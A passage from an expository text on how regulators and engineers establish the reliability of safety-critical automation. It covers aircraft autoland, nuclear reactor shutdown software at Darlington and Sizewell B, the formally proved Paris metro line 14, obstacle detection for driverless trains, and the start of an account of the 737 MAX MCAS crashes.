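The ground equipment therefore has its own reliability targets. For landings without a decision height, EASA limits the probability of false guidance to 0.5 × 10⁻⁹ and the probability of an ILS signal failing to 2 × 10⁻⁶. The limit for false guidance is 4,000 times stricter because the aircraft can detect a missing signal and go around. Aircraft on the ground can also distort the localizer beam by reflecting it, so controllers keep an area around the runway clear. This keeps the landing system within its operating domain but reduces the number of flights busy airports can handle.

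### Showing that the system meets the target

Manufacturers must show that dangerous failures are rare enough and that the system lands accurately when nothing has failed. They assess failures with fault trees and component analysis, then create selected failures in a simulator and in flight to check their effects. EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (2022) gives the following accuracy limits.

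| Event | Limit when all conditions vary normally | Limit with one condition at its worst |
|---|---|---|
| Touchdown less than 200 ft past the start of the runway | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Touchdown too far along the runway | 10⁻⁶ (beyond 2,700 ft) | 10⁻⁵ (beyond 3,000 ft) |
| Outer wheels more than 70 ft from the centreline of a 150 ft runway | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Landing load beyond the structural limit | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
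| Wing tip, engine or propeller touches the ground before the wheels | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ |

Most of these limits are looser than one in ten million because exceeding them need not cause a crash. An aircraft whose outer tyre is 70 feet from the centreline, for example, still has five feet of runway beyond it.

To estimate such small probabilities, engineers simulate very large numbers of landings. For each run, they draw a wind, a weight, a centre of gravity and a set of beacon errors at random from the ranges expected in service, then calculate where and how hard the aircraft touches down. To support a claim of one in a million, they need about three million runs without a touchdown outside a limit, and the simulation must be accurate.

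Flight tests are useful mainly for checking the simulation, because engineers can compare each landing with its prediction. Manufacturers have typically flown about 100 landings, which on their own could show only that no more than about 3% of landings would exceed a limit. The tests should reach the full wind limits, although both regulators can accept four landings at 80% of a limit if the aircraft has enough margin. The regulators also limit how far results can be extrapolated to high airports, where the air is thinner. Test landings at 5,000 feet above sea level can support approval up to 8,000 feet, but at 11,000 feet or above the regulators give no extra credit for simulation. Engineers must also simulate approaches over sea walls and steep slopes, because sudden changes in the ground beneath the aircraft affect the radio altimeter.

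Automation makes this evidence easier to collect. A pilot following a head-up display cannot fly millions of landings, and pilots vary, so the FAA typically asks for at least 1,000 simulated and 100 real landings with these displays, flown by pilots with different levels of experience.

The standard for completing a landing is much lower than for safety. Both regulators accept that system problems will cause go-arounds below 500 feet on up to 5% of approaches. A go-around is the closest option a landing aircraft has to a safe state, and designers can use it to handle faults that would otherwise count against the accident target.

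BEA introduced automation in stages. At first the autopilot controlled only the flare. The pilot, who could see the runway, steered by hand and was ready to disconnect the autopilot. Engineers then added control of the throttles and left automatic steering engaged for longer. A Trident made its first fully automatic landing at a research airfield in March 1964, and the first automatic landing with passengers followed in June 1965. Regulators approved the Trident for decision heights down to 100 feet in 1968, and for progressively worse conditions in 1972 and 1975.

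BEA could gather evidence in clear weather, while the pilot was still a useful fallback. Much of that evidence also applied in fog, because the autopilot followed the same beams in any visibility. Regulators still use this advantage. An airline needs separate permission to use an aircraft's approved equipment in fog, which the FAA's *Criteria for Approval/Authorization of All Weather Operations (AWO)* (2018) covers. In Europe, airlines must first collect data from their own operations. North Macedonia's Civil Aviation Agency, in its *OPS-CHK-007 LVO Approval checklist* (2025), recommends 100 approaches for decision heights below 50 feet.

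### Landing when the pilot cannot

Some light aircraft now have an automatic landing system for emergencies. A passenger can activate it if the pilot collapses, or it can activate itself when it detects that the pilot may be incapacitated. It then flies the aircraft to a suitable airport and lands it without help. Without the system, an aircraft with no other pilot on board would probably crash.

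This justifies a much lower standard of reliability once an emergency has begun. A system that failed in one emergency out of ten would still save most of the people it was meant to save. Needless activation requires a stricter limit. Suppose that pilots become incapacitated once in a million flight hours, and that the system fails in 1% of its landings. It would cut deaths from incapacitation by 99%. But if it also took over needlessly once in 10,000 hours and nobody could cancel it, its failed landings on those flights would cause as many crashes as pilot incapacitation did before.

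American certification rules for small aircraft make a similar distinction. Equipment needed for safe flight must work throughout the approved operating conditions, while other equipment must not harm the aircraft or the people in it. An optional emergency system seems to belong in the second group, so needless or faulty activation would be a central concern in its approval. Garmin's Autoland was the first certified system of this kind, according to the award citation quoted by King Air Magazine.

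Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, as ABC News reported in *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025). A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers had left Aspen, Colorado, when it suddenly lost cabin pressure. The system activated automatically and landed the aircraft safely near Denver. The pilots were conscious throughout, and FLYING's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real-World Test* reports that they chose to leave it engaged because of the complex flying conditions. Without Autoland, the two pilots would have landed the aircraft themselves, which is a much harder standard to beat than a probable crash.

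The landing showed that the system could handle a real emergency from activation to touchdown. Blackhawk Aerospace, which had installed the system ten months earlier, said the landing had moved the technology from theoretical to proven. But one success in one attempt rules out only failure probabilities above 95%, at 95% confidence.

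## Computerised reactor shutdown at Darlington and Sizewell B

Shutting down a nuclear reactor is easier to automate than landing an aircraft. A protection system compares sensor readings of quantities such as temperature, pressure and neutron level with set limits. If a reading crosses its limit, the system releases the control rods, which drop into the core and stop the chain reaction. The system has to act before an operator could work out what is wrong. But it is rarely needed, and it can trip the reactor whenever there is doubt, because a shut-down reactor is in a safe state. The system must also keep the reactor safe after shutdown, when it still needs cooling.

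Engineers originally built protection systems from hard-wired circuits, whose wiring, rather than a program, determines what they do. Some people in the British nuclear industry believed that if such a system was simple enough, nobody needed to worry about design faults. Littlewood and colleagues describe several advantages of using computers instead. Computers can calculate quantities that no sensor measures directly, and so detect some faults sooner. They can also test themselves continuously, and they need fewer cables, which reduces the risk of fire. But their programs are too large to test completely, so in the late 1980s regulators in Canada and Britain had to decide how much other evidence to require.

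### Darlington: comparing the program with its requirements

The Darlington station in Ontario has two independent shutdown systems, each with three channels. Each channel has one computer for trip decisions and another for displays and tests, so the trip computer deals only with safety. The two systems use different kinds of computer and shut the reactor down by different means, which makes a common-cause failure less likely.

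Darlington was ready to start in the late 1980s, but the Canadian regulator had never judged a safety system that depended on software. Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum (2011), in *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry*, recall that the utility, Ontario Hydro, and the reactor's manufacturer had tested the programs rigorously, but that their requirements documents were not detailed enough. The regulator asked the computer scientist David Parnas for advice, and he proposed a way to compare the finished programs with a precise statement of what they should do.

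Engineers from the utility and the manufacturer first wrote that statement as a set of tables. They used the existing documents and their knowledge of the reactor, but did not consult the code. Other analysts worked from the code alone and wrote a table for each subprogram, showing the outputs it would produce for any inputs. A separate team then compared the two sets of tables and investigated every difference.

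Suppose, as an invented example, that a trip signal must come on when the pressure reaches 100 units and go off only when the pressure falls below 95. Between those values it stays as it was, so that it doesn't flicker on and off. The programmer's routine calculates a margin of 100 minus the pressure. If the margin is less than zero, the routine turns the signal on. If the margin is more than five, it turns the signal off. Otherwise it leaves the signal alone.

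The analyst's table must describe the routine in terms of pressure, so the margin has to be eliminated. A margin below zero means a pressure above 100, and a margin above five means a pressure below 95. The comparison then looks like this:

| Pressure | Signal according to the requirements | Signal according to the program |
|---|---|---|
| Below 95 | Off | Off |
| At least 95 but below 100 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
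| Exactly 100 | On | Unchanged |
| Above 100 | On | On |

If the pressure rises to exactly 100 and stays there, the program will not trip the reactor. Random tests could easily miss this, but comparing the tables reveals it without running the program. The analysts would then have to decide whether the difference matters in the plant. If the engineers had chosen the wrong limit and the programmer had copied it, the tables would agree and the comparison would not reveal the error.

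In each table, no two rows may overlap, and the rows together must cover every case. Wassyng and Lawford's *Lessons Learned from a Successful Implementation of Formal Methods* reproduces a real table for a pair of buttons, one of which requests a particular neutron-power limit while the other cancels it. The table has to cover the case where someone presses both at once, and it treats the limit as requested. A later version also allows for how real buttons behave. It ignores a press until the signal has lasted for a set time, and treats a button as stuck if the signal lasts too long. A programmer therefore needs several definitions to know exactly what to write for even two buttons.

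At the end of the comparison, the utility and the manufacturer presented the results to the regulator at a meeting moderated by an independent consultant. The regulator concluded that the systems would work correctly and safely, and granted a provisional licence in 1990. The finished plant had stood idle in the meantime, a delay that Wassyng and colleagues describe as extremely costly.

The shutdown software had been judged safe, but the licence allowed no changes to it. To assess even a modest change with confidence, the regulator thought it might have to repeat the whole comparison as well as the testing. Because the software's structure made that too much work, the regulator gave Ontario Hydro several years to redesign the programs so that engineers could maintain them.

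For the redesign, engineers listed the changes they expected to make and tried to confine each to a single module. They gave constants a permitted range and checked the program for the whole range, so that they could later adjust a value within it without a new proof. Each routine had to read all its inputs, then do its calculations, then set its outputs, because this order made the mathematics easier. Instead of making one large comparison between the requirements and the code, they now compared the requirements with the design and the design with the code. The regulator followed the development from the start and audited the result by examining in depth a slice of the software that the developers could not predict.

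Wassyng and Lawford put the redesigned software for the first shutdown system at about 40,000 lines, including comments, with about 33,000 in FORTRAN and 7,000 in assembly language. It handled 84 inputs and 27 outputs. Both worked on the project as consultants to the utility, so their favourable view of its methods is not independent. But the software had to be redesigned after it had been successfully verified, which is good evidence for their main lesson that checking is much harder when developers leave it until the end.

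### Sizewell B: four computers and a simpler backup

Sizewell B's primary protection system has four redundant channels and trips the reactor if any two signal a trip, so one faulty channel can neither cause a trip nor prevent one. The system fails to trip only if at least three channels are faulty at once. If each channel has a hidden hardware fault 1% of the time, independently of the others, the probability of this is about four in a million. This calculation does not apply to programming errors, because all four channels run identical software and would share any error in it.

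The plant therefore also has a hard-wired secondary protection system that uses no computers. The safety case required the computerised system to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands, and the hard-wired system no more than once in 10,000, so it depended more heavily on the simpler technology. For a fault that both systems can detect, the two figures would give a combined failure probability of one in ten million if the systems fail independently.

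The primary system has 100,000 lines of code, excluding configuration data, compared with Darlington's 40,000. The comparison is rough because the two counts may treat comments differently. The specification was also less formal than Darlington's new tables. It consisted of structured English documents, with logic diagrams added to make the functions unambiguous. Sizewell B was also to have used a French computer system called Controbloc P20, which Littlewood and colleagues cite as an example of a development that grew too complex to finish.

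Checking the protection software took about as much effort as developing it, whereas an independent assessment in the defence industry might cost a few percent of the development budget. The buyer's own assessors used different techniques from the supplier's and produced new evidence, so part of their work became a separate leg of the safety case. Experience at Sizewell suggested that experts reading the code can be very good at finding faults, although different review methods tend to find different kinds.

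The assessors, including the regulator, agreed that the software met its target of one failure in 1,000 demands. They based this on the quality of the development work, analysis of the finished program and tests of the running system. Other specialists wanted more confidence in the same claim. They asked for further tests, with simulated demands that matched the mix expected in service, so that the failure probability could be calculated directly. Littlewood and colleagues found no agreed principle for deciding whether the extra confidence was necessary.

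Each test of the Sizewell system took about five minutes, so the 4,603 failure-free tests needed for 99% confidence would have taken only 16 days on one test rig. Building a simulator and an oracle that assessors could trust would have been harder than running the tests. The study group recommended that future safety cases for reactor protection include a measurement of this kind. That seems right for a system with such a modest target, because the measurement is feasible and the other evidence gives little indication of how often the system will fail.

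### Why regulators limit the claim

A claim limit is the best reliability figure that a regulator will accept for a type of system, whatever its test results. British practice was to accept no claim better than one failure in 100,000 demands for a redundant system without design diversity. Littlewood and colleagues supported this limit for identical software running in several channels, and said that a complex or novel system might justify only a weaker claim.

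The British nuclear inspectorate had already set a stricter limit for software in 1991. It would accept a figure of about one failure in 10,000 demands, but only if the developers followed recognised standards, showed that the requirements were correct, traced each design feature back to them, and submitted the final product to independent analysis and testing. The inspectorate thought nobody could practicably demonstrate one failure in 100,000 demands, partly because formal methods were not yet ready for industrial use.

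The limit roughly matches what testing can support. At five minutes a test, testing a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands would take 160 days on one rig, and testing a claim of one in 100,000 would take more than four years. Using several rigs would shorten the testing but would not make the simulated faults more realistic. A limit also protects against errors that the calculation leaves out, such as a shared misunderstanding of how the plant behaves.

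Claim limits affect the design of the whole plant. Suppose the plant's safety case requires that shutdown fail on no more than one demand in ten million, but the regulator will accept no claim better than one failure in 10,000 demands for the software. Improving the program cannot make up the difference, so the designers must add another means of shutdown that fails no more than once in 1,000 demands, and show that the two are unlikely to fail together.

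Adding a second computer system might not make shutdown reliable enough. Since separately written programs often fail on the same inputs, the study group suggested assuming that software diversity improves reliability by little more than a factor of ten. On that basis, two programs that each fail once in 10,000 demands would both fail about once in 100,000 demands, instead of the once in 100 million expected if their failures were independent. Darlington's two systems differ in more than their software, so this rule may underestimate their combined reliability, but regulators still could not simply multiply their failure probabilities.

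The argument is stronger if the backup is very simple and hard-wired. If the circuit does little more than compare a reading with a limit, an assessor may be able to examine it thoroughly enough to rule out certain design faults. The assessor can then trust the backup because it is simple, without having to assume that two complicated systems have unrelated faults. The study group applied the same reasoning to the main system, holding that the safest design is usually the simplest one that does the job and that designers should isolate the trip function from everything else.

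Regulators also check how much the plant's safety depends on the reliability figure they have accepted. They ask the plant's owner to recalculate the risk with a less reliable protection system, and look for a margin between the reliability the plant needs and the reliability the evidence supports. If the plant would still be acceptably safe with a system ten times more likely to fail, an error in the accepted figure is less serious.

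French regulators avoided much of this argument. The first of France's 1,300-megawatt reactors, at Paluel, had a computerised protection system when it started up in 1984. Regulators relied mainly on evidence that the design complied with set rules, and did not require a probabilistic analysis before licensing. Assessors therefore did not have to defend a reliability figure they could not measure precisely, but without such a figure it is harder to decide how much backup the software needs.

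### The record in service

Some Canadian-designed CANDU reactors began using programmable computers to make trip decisions in the early 1980s. By 1991 the computers had run for a total of 288 computer-years, and all their failures had been in the safe direction, making an unnecessary trip more likely rather than a missed one. None of these failures had actually caused an unnecessary trip. In the conventional parts of the same systems, about one failure in four was potentially unsafe.

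Littlewood and colleagues attribute this largely to the computers' ability to check themselves. The computers repeatedly tested their processors and memory, and used watchdogs, timers that raise an alarm or force a safe response if a program stops running normally. Such checks can detect a fault before the plant needs the system and turn that fault into a safe failure. As in the American telephone network, the extra code can be worthwhile, provided that assessors can still understand the program.

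The record is strong evidence that computers can handle their own breakdowns well, but much weaker evidence about mistakes in the trip logic, which may stay hidden until a particular emergency occurs. If unsafe failures occur at a constant rate, 288 computer-years without one establish with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about one in 96 computer-years. Even this calculation assumes that the computers fail independently, although copies of a program share the same faults. Real demands on the shutdown systems are so rare that simulated ones can provide more relevant evidence.

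### The regulators' position in 2026

*Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026), by the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software, sets out the common position of regulators and their technical advisers in nine countries, including Britain, Canada and China. It has no legal force of its own. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission takes part in the task force's meetings and has published earlier versions as a technical reference, but does not endorse the document for its own regulatory use.

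The reliability limit has hardly changed since 1991. Regulators are to treat any claim better than one failure in 10,000 demands with "extreme caution", and may not accept a claim of high reliability that a developer has based on combining several unreliable systems. For example, four programs that each fail once in ten demands do not count as one that fails once in 10,000. Where a plant needs two diverse safety systems and one uses computers, the document recommends considering a simple system without computers for the other.

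The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software also recommends statistical testing wherever practicable, which critics had wanted as extra evidence at Sizewell. To support a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands at 99% confidence, it calls for about 50,000 tests without failure. Testers must also validate any software they use to simulate faults in the plant. Operating experience cannot justify a safety system by itself, and it counts only if the earlier conditions were equivalent to those in the new plant.

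Several of the rules on complexity would have helped at Darlington. The plant's owner and the regulator must agree at the start of a project what evidence will show that the system is safe. Developers must justify any unnecessary feature that adds complexity. Their programs should run in a fixed sequence as far as possible and may not allocate extra memory while running, because both restrictions make their behaviour easier to predict. Control systems, which run the plant from moment to moment, tend to be more complex than protection systems, so the task force advises owners to claim little reliability for control systems and to rely on simpler protection systems to reduce the risk.

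Formal methods have become more established since 1991, but regulators still accept them only if developers show that the method has already succeeded on a comparable system and state what it cannot cover. The task force also notes that few people have the necessary expertise.

The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software states that its existing positions also apply to robotics, autonomous systems and AI, including machine learning, and the document has no separate chapter on AI. This is a demanding standard for a neural network, whose behaviour depends on numerical weights learned from examples. The task force defines software to include all data that determine how a calculation runs, which would cover those weights. Developers must be able to trace the code to its requirements and verify it against them, but a single weight does not usually correspond to any particular requirement.

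In 1998, Littlewood and colleagues advised against using neural networks for the most critical functions. One of their objections was that a system that keeps learning may become less reliable, so its past performance does not guarantee its future performance. Developers can meet that objection by fixing the weights before the system enters service, but they would still have to explain how the weights satisfy the requirements.

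## Driverless metros: simplifying the environment and proving the software

A train can usually reach a safe state by stopping, much as a reactor can by shutting down. On 15 October 1998, the Paris transport operator RATP opened metro line 14, whose trains have no drivers. Its engineers had designed the railway so that the trains would encounter few unexpected situations, and had proved mathematically that the safety software met its specification. They developed the program and its proof together, unlike Darlington's analysts, who at first checked programs that others had already finished.

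The line began with seven stations on 7.2 kilometres of track. Its 19 trains could run 85 seconds apart and carry 25,000 passengers an hour in each direction, according to *B*, a presentation from RATP's safety software workshop (Pelhate, 2001).

### What a driverless train decides

Gurnik, Matowicki and colleagues (2026), in *The Latest Advancements in Fully Automated Train Operation*, describe the four grades of automation (GoA) that railways use.

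| Grade | Who drives | Staff on board |
|---|---|---|
| GoA1 | The driver | Driver |
| GoA2 | The computer, while the driver supervises | Driver |
| GoA3 | The computer | Attendant for doors, emergencies and helping passengers |
| GoA4 | The computer | None |

Line 14 operates at GoA4, but even at GoA1 a protection system may brake the train without asking the driver.

Bonvoisin (2017), in *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP*, shows how a modern metro divides the work. Trackside computers collect the trains' positions and the state of the signalling, and give each train a limit that it must not pass. A computer on the train works out how fast it can go and still stop before the limit, and brakes if the train exceeds that speed. If v is the speed, τ the delay before the brakes act and a the deceleration, the stopping distance is

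d = vτ + v²/2a

A train travelling at 40 km/h stops in about 67 metres, assuming a one-second delay before braking and a deceleration of 1.1 metres per second squared.

A separate function handles ordinary driving, such as accelerating and stopping at the right point along the platform. RATP does not class the stopping point as safety-critical, presumably because the protection software should brake the train if the driving software makes a dangerous mistake. This leaves less software to prove. The automation also controls the doors and must keep them shut until the train has stopped in the right place.

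### A simpler railway

Drivers spend much of their time watching the track, but there is little to watch for on line 14. It has no level crossings or freight trains, and platform doors keep passengers off the rails. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) point out in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* that driverless trains have run for decades in closed environments like this, where engineers can disregard unexpected obstacles. The remaining dangers mostly involve trains, points and doors, whose positions the railway can measure with its own equipment.

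The simplification had limits. Pelhate lists possible mixed operation among the system's requirements, which presumably meant running driverless trains alongside trains with drivers. The software therefore had to handle more than one kind of traffic, even though the line's own trains were all alike.

If a train loses contact with the trackside computers or detects a fault, it can brake. Stopping in a tunnel can still create problems, for example if a passenger falls ill, so line 14 has cameras and intercoms that connect its trains and platforms with remote staff. The computers make the urgent decisions, and people deal with unusual situations once the train has stopped.

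### Writing the program and the proof together

RATP had learned from SACEM, the computerised protection system on its RER A suburban line, where drivers still drove the trains. Bonvoisin puts SACEM's application software at more than 60,000 lines, three times the figure from Littlewood and colleagues. Before SACEM entered service in 1989, engineers began to doubt that their tests were enough. They wrote a formal specification of the finished program with the computer scientist Jean-Raymond Abrial and found about 20 unsafe scenarios. According to Pelhate, this delayed the opening by a year.

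For line 14, RATP and its partners turned Abrial's B method into an industrial process. In B, an engineer writes an abstract model containing data, the operations that may change it, and an invariant, a property that must always hold. The engineer then refines the model into a program, proving at each step that the new version conforms to the previous one.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that engineers divide a line into blocks and require that two trains never occupy the same block. If pos(t) is the block that train t occupies, the invariant is

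if t ≠ u, then pos(t) ≠ pos(u)

The model has one operation, which moves train t into block b and is allowed only if b is empty. The B method then produces a proof obligation, a statement that someone must prove before the development can continue. Here, the engineer must show that if the invariant holds before a permitted move, it also holds afterwards. Only t has moved, so all the other trains are still in different blocks, and none of them is in b. The invariant therefore still holds.

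The engineer must also prove that the trains start in different blocks. Together, the two proofs cover every possible sequence of moves, for any number of trains. If the engineer had forgotten to require that b be empty, the first proof would have failed, because another train could already have been in b.

A working program should not have to search through every train to find out whether a block is free. In the next version, the engineer therefore adds a table, occ, with a yes or no for each block. *Foundations of the B Method* uses the term "glueing invariant" for the rule that connects two such versions:

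occ(b) = yes exactly when pos(t) = b for some train t

The new operation checks that occ(b) is "no", sets it to "yes", and sets the entry for the train's old block to "no". The engineer must prove that this always corresponds to a permitted move in the abstract model and that the table stays accurate. If the programmer forgets to clear the old block, the table will show a train where there is none, which would gradually bring the line to a halt. Clearing the wrong block would be worse, because the program might then send a train into an occupied block. Either mistake breaks the glueing invariant, so the proof fails.

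Engineers keep refining the model until it contains only simple instructions, which a translator turns into a conventional programming language. They never have to prove the whole program against the original property at once.

Pelhate reports that line 14's safety software consisted of 1,150 components and 115,000 lines of B, which produced 27,800 proof obligations and 86,000 lines of Ada code. Bonvoisin gives 150,000 lines of Ada, but Pelhate's figure comes with a fuller breakdown and is probably more reliable. Engineers used an interactive prover for the obligations that an automatic prover could not prove, and had to work out whether each one was true but difficult to prove, or false because of a design mistake.

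The proofs replaced tests of individual parts of the program, but engineers still tested how the parts worked together and whether the complete software functioned correctly. Pelhate puts the total cost at about the same as for conventional development.

The makers of the proof tool say nobody found a bug in testing or in service after the proof was complete. *Automated Property Verification for Large Scale B Models with ProB*, by Leuschel, Falampin and colleagues, also reports no malfunction since the line opened. *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024), by CLEARSY, the tool's distributor, quotes an RATP manager who called the software "almost perfect the first time". These sources all have some connection with the method or its suppliers, but a serious failure on a busy metro line would have been hard to hide.

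Even so, the trains' service record could not replace the proof. If 19 trains ran 18 hours a day for 25 years, they would accumulate about three million hours. If no dangerous failure occurred in that time, the record would support only a claim, at 95% confidence, that the rate of such failures was no more than about one per million hours.

### What the proof leaves open

The block example contains a mistake that no proof would reveal. It assumes that a train is always in exactly one block, but a real train occupies two while it crosses from one to the next. If the program marks the old block as empty when the front of the train leaves it, another train may enter while the rear carriages are still there. The trains could then collide even though the program is correct according to the model. Engineers have to find such errors by reviewing the model or testing the system.

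B also covered only code that runs in sequence without interruption. According to Pelhate, it did not cover timing or the basic software that runs the computer. It could not ensure that a sensor reported a train's true position either.

The proof also relies on data about the track. Siemens used B to develop control software for the metro in San Juan, Puerto Rico, but the proof assumed facts about the network's layout. Leuschel and colleagues used another tool to check those assumptions against the actual data. RATP now has a similar tool, which checks that a line's data meet the safety requirements and that the supplier has converted them correctly for the computer.

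Hardware faults need a different defence, because a correct program can still give a wrong answer on a faulty processor. SACEM used a coded processor, which stores numbers in a form that reveals most errors. If it stored every number as a multiple of 97, for example, 5 would become 485 and 8 would become 776. Their sum, 1,261, would also be a multiple of 97. A random fault would usually produce a number that is not, and the train could then brake. About one random error in 97 would still pass this check, so a practical system needs a much larger multiplier. Pelhate describes line 14's Ada code as "secured", which suggests it had similar protection.

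RATP also tried B for interlocking, the equipment that prevents conflicting routes, but found the language too unfamiliar to signalling engineers. It instead adopted a method that checks signalling designs automatically. Since 2002, French law has required an independent assessor for new urban rail systems, and RATP also makes its own assessment.

### Driverless trains on open lines

Most railways cannot copy line 14's closed track. Gurnik and colleagues describe regional lines with ageing equipment, mixed passenger and freight traffic, no fences and frequent unprotected level crossings. Signalling computers locate trains but do not detect cars or people on the track. The train therefore has to detect obstacles itself, and can safely go only as fast as still lets it stop within the range of its sensors.

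Dutch Railways tested automatic stabling between June and September 2025 on the line between Hengelo and Enschede. Braakman, Lammers and colleagues (2026) report in *Results of automatically stabling a train* that a converted passenger train made 49 automatic runs without passengers, covering about 392 kilometres in 9 hours and 45 minutes. A safety driver was on board, and a remote driver could stop the train and take over. If the obstacle detection unit failed, the train braked and remained stopped until the fault cleared.

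The cameras that the moving train relied on could consistently detect a person 50 metres away in good daylight. With the delay and deceleration used earlier, the train can stop within that distance from 34 km/h. It needs 247 metres to stop from 80 km/h, the highest running speed Braakman and colleagues report, and would need about 583 metres from the line's limit of 125 km/h. They suggest considering a limit of 30 km/h outside yards and stations, which would be safer but less efficient.

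After early problems that required the safety driver to intervene, the train stopped at least 15 metres from buffer stops and other trains, and testers reported no missed obstacles. But the obstacle tests were run at only 20 km/h in good weather, and the detection-range tests used an adult-sized mannequin in a reflective vest to represent a person. Even if there had been no dangerous failures, a trial of 9 hours and 45 minutes would support only the claim that such failures happen no more than about once every three hours.

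A Czech railcar called EDITA has carried passengers on a 24-kilometre country line. AŽD, the signalling company that developed it, says EDITA travelled more than 3,000 kilometres between April and early October 2025, at up to 60 km/h, without a software or control malfunction. It stopped for a herd of sheep, a hare, a doe and a car that had ignored a stop signal at a level crossing. At 95% confidence, 3,000 kilometres without a dangerous failure would show only that such failures happen less often than about once every 1,000 kilometres. Czech law still required a driver to supervise, according to *Czech driverless train hits open track* (2025), an AFP story. AŽD wants to run a fully autonomous daily service on another line by 2030.

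Engineers can also move some obstacle detection off the train. Kampík, in *ATO GoA3/4 in the Czech Republic*, describes sensors at level crossings that detect an obstacle within 0.6 seconds and limit an approaching train to 10 km/h. The train can start braking before its own cameras detect the obstacle. Like platform doors, these sensors simplify the train's task by changing the railway around it.

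German companies have started with empty trains moving into and out of service. Global Railway Review's *Siemens Mobility proves fully automated GoA4 train operation* describes a demonstration in which a train started on command, tested itself and travelled without a driver on an open network. In Moscow, a train has run on city lines with nobody in the cab, according to *Russia Puts Fully Self-Driving Train on Open City Rails* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state media outlet. Copenhagen has ordered 226 driverless trains for its suburban network, with full driverless operation planned for 2033, according to Railway News' *Siemens, Stadler Confirm €3B Copenhagen S-Bane GoA4 Train Deal* (2026).

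### The evidence that obstacle detection needs

Obstacle detectors generally use neural networks trained on labelled images. Engineers can prove some properties of neural networks, but to prove that a detector recognises every obstacle, they would first need a mathematical definition of how every obstacle looks to a camera.

Testing alone would take too long to prove that the software is safe. Shubinsky, Rozenberg and Schäbe (2024), in *Methods for Ensuring and Proving Functional Safety of Automatic Train Operation Systems*, assumed a requirement of SIL 2, which allows a continuously working system one dangerous failure every one million to ten million hours. One train would need more than 100 years of testing to produce a single such failure. They also concluded from prototypes that railways could not yet fully trust automatic operation without an operator.

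Gleirscher and colleagues tried to reach a stricter target by combining detectors. For freight trains travelling at up to 120 km/h, they allow no more than one missed obstacle in ten million hours. They assume an obstacle or degraded sensor data occurs twice a day, and that each detector misses 4% of these events. Two independent detectors would both miss 0.04², or 0.16%, of events. Three independent pairs would all miss 0.0016³, or about four in a billion. At two events a day, the train would miss an obstacle about once in three billion hours, roughly 300 times less often than the target allows.

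That result depends on all six detectors failing independently. To make this more likely, Gleirscher and colleagues pair a neural network with conventional image processing and compare which parts of each image the two methods rely on. But different methods can still fail on the same object, just as Knight and Leveson's programmers made mistakes on the same parts of a problem. The target allows the six detectors together to miss about one obstacle in 830,000. If one in 100,000 were of a kind that none of them could recognise, the system would miss obstacles at about eight times the permitted rate. Gleirscher and colleagues acknowledge that the European railway standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy as a defence only against random hardware faults, not against imperfect training.

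The design also brakes the train if any one detector reports an obstacle, so adding detectors is likely to cause more unnecessary stops. Too many such stops would make the service unusable.

*Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (Hunter, McDermid and Burton, 2024) warns that an average detection score can hide a serious weakness. If one obstacle in 1,000 is a person lying on the track, a detector could miss every such person and still score 99.9%. Testers therefore need separate results for different kinds of obstacle, weather and light, including rare combinations.

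Regulators have no settled standard for judging this evidence. safe.trAIn (2025), a German research project on driverless regional trains, found no safety standard for AI-based perception on railways. An EU regulation allows simplified approval if a computer vision system has similar functions and interfaces to the driver it replaces. Comparing the system with a driver could be fairer than requiring the train to stop for everything, since a human driver at 125 km/h could not stop for someone 100 metres ahead either. However, Tagiew and Balaji (2025), in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*, found too few published measurements of how well drivers detect obstacles for this comparison to be easy.

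## The Boeing 737 MAX: reliability that depended on the pilots

The Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that entered service in May 2017, had a new flight-control function that could push the aircraft's nose down without a pilot's approval. Boeing expected the pilots to notice any mistake and correct it within seconds, whereas a driverless train has to be safe with nobody in the cab to correct it. The function was therefore not fully automated, and Boeing let it depend on a single sensor. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from such a sensor led to two crashes that killed 346 people.

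### What MCAS did

The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, and they tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, explains that Boeing dealt with the problem by changing the aircraft's shape and adding a function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Without MCAS, the aircraft might not have met American handling rules, according to *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel that examined how the FAA had approved the aircraft.

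MCAS activated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. If the angle of attack passed a threshold, MCAS tilted the stabilizer, the horizontal surface at the tail, to bring the nose down. Once the angle fell, MCAS moved the stabilizer back. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the measured angle stayed high, MCAS moved the stabilizer again five seconds later.

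The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose. MCAS used only one of them on each flight, alternating between the two. If the sensor in use was stuck on a high reading, lowering the nose would not change the reading, so MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly.

### Three flights with a faulty sensor

This happened on three flights. Two of them were consecutive flights by the same Lion Air aircraft with different crews.

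| Flight | Left sensor's reading compared with the right | What the crew did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, flight before the accident | About 20° higher | Countered several movements, then switched off the electric trim and adjusted the stabilizer by hand | Landed safely |
| Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | About 20° higher | Countered more than 20 movements, the last few only partly | 189 people died |
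| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 | Up to 59° higher | Countered the first movement partly and the second fully, switched off the electric trim, then apparently switched it back on | 157 people died |

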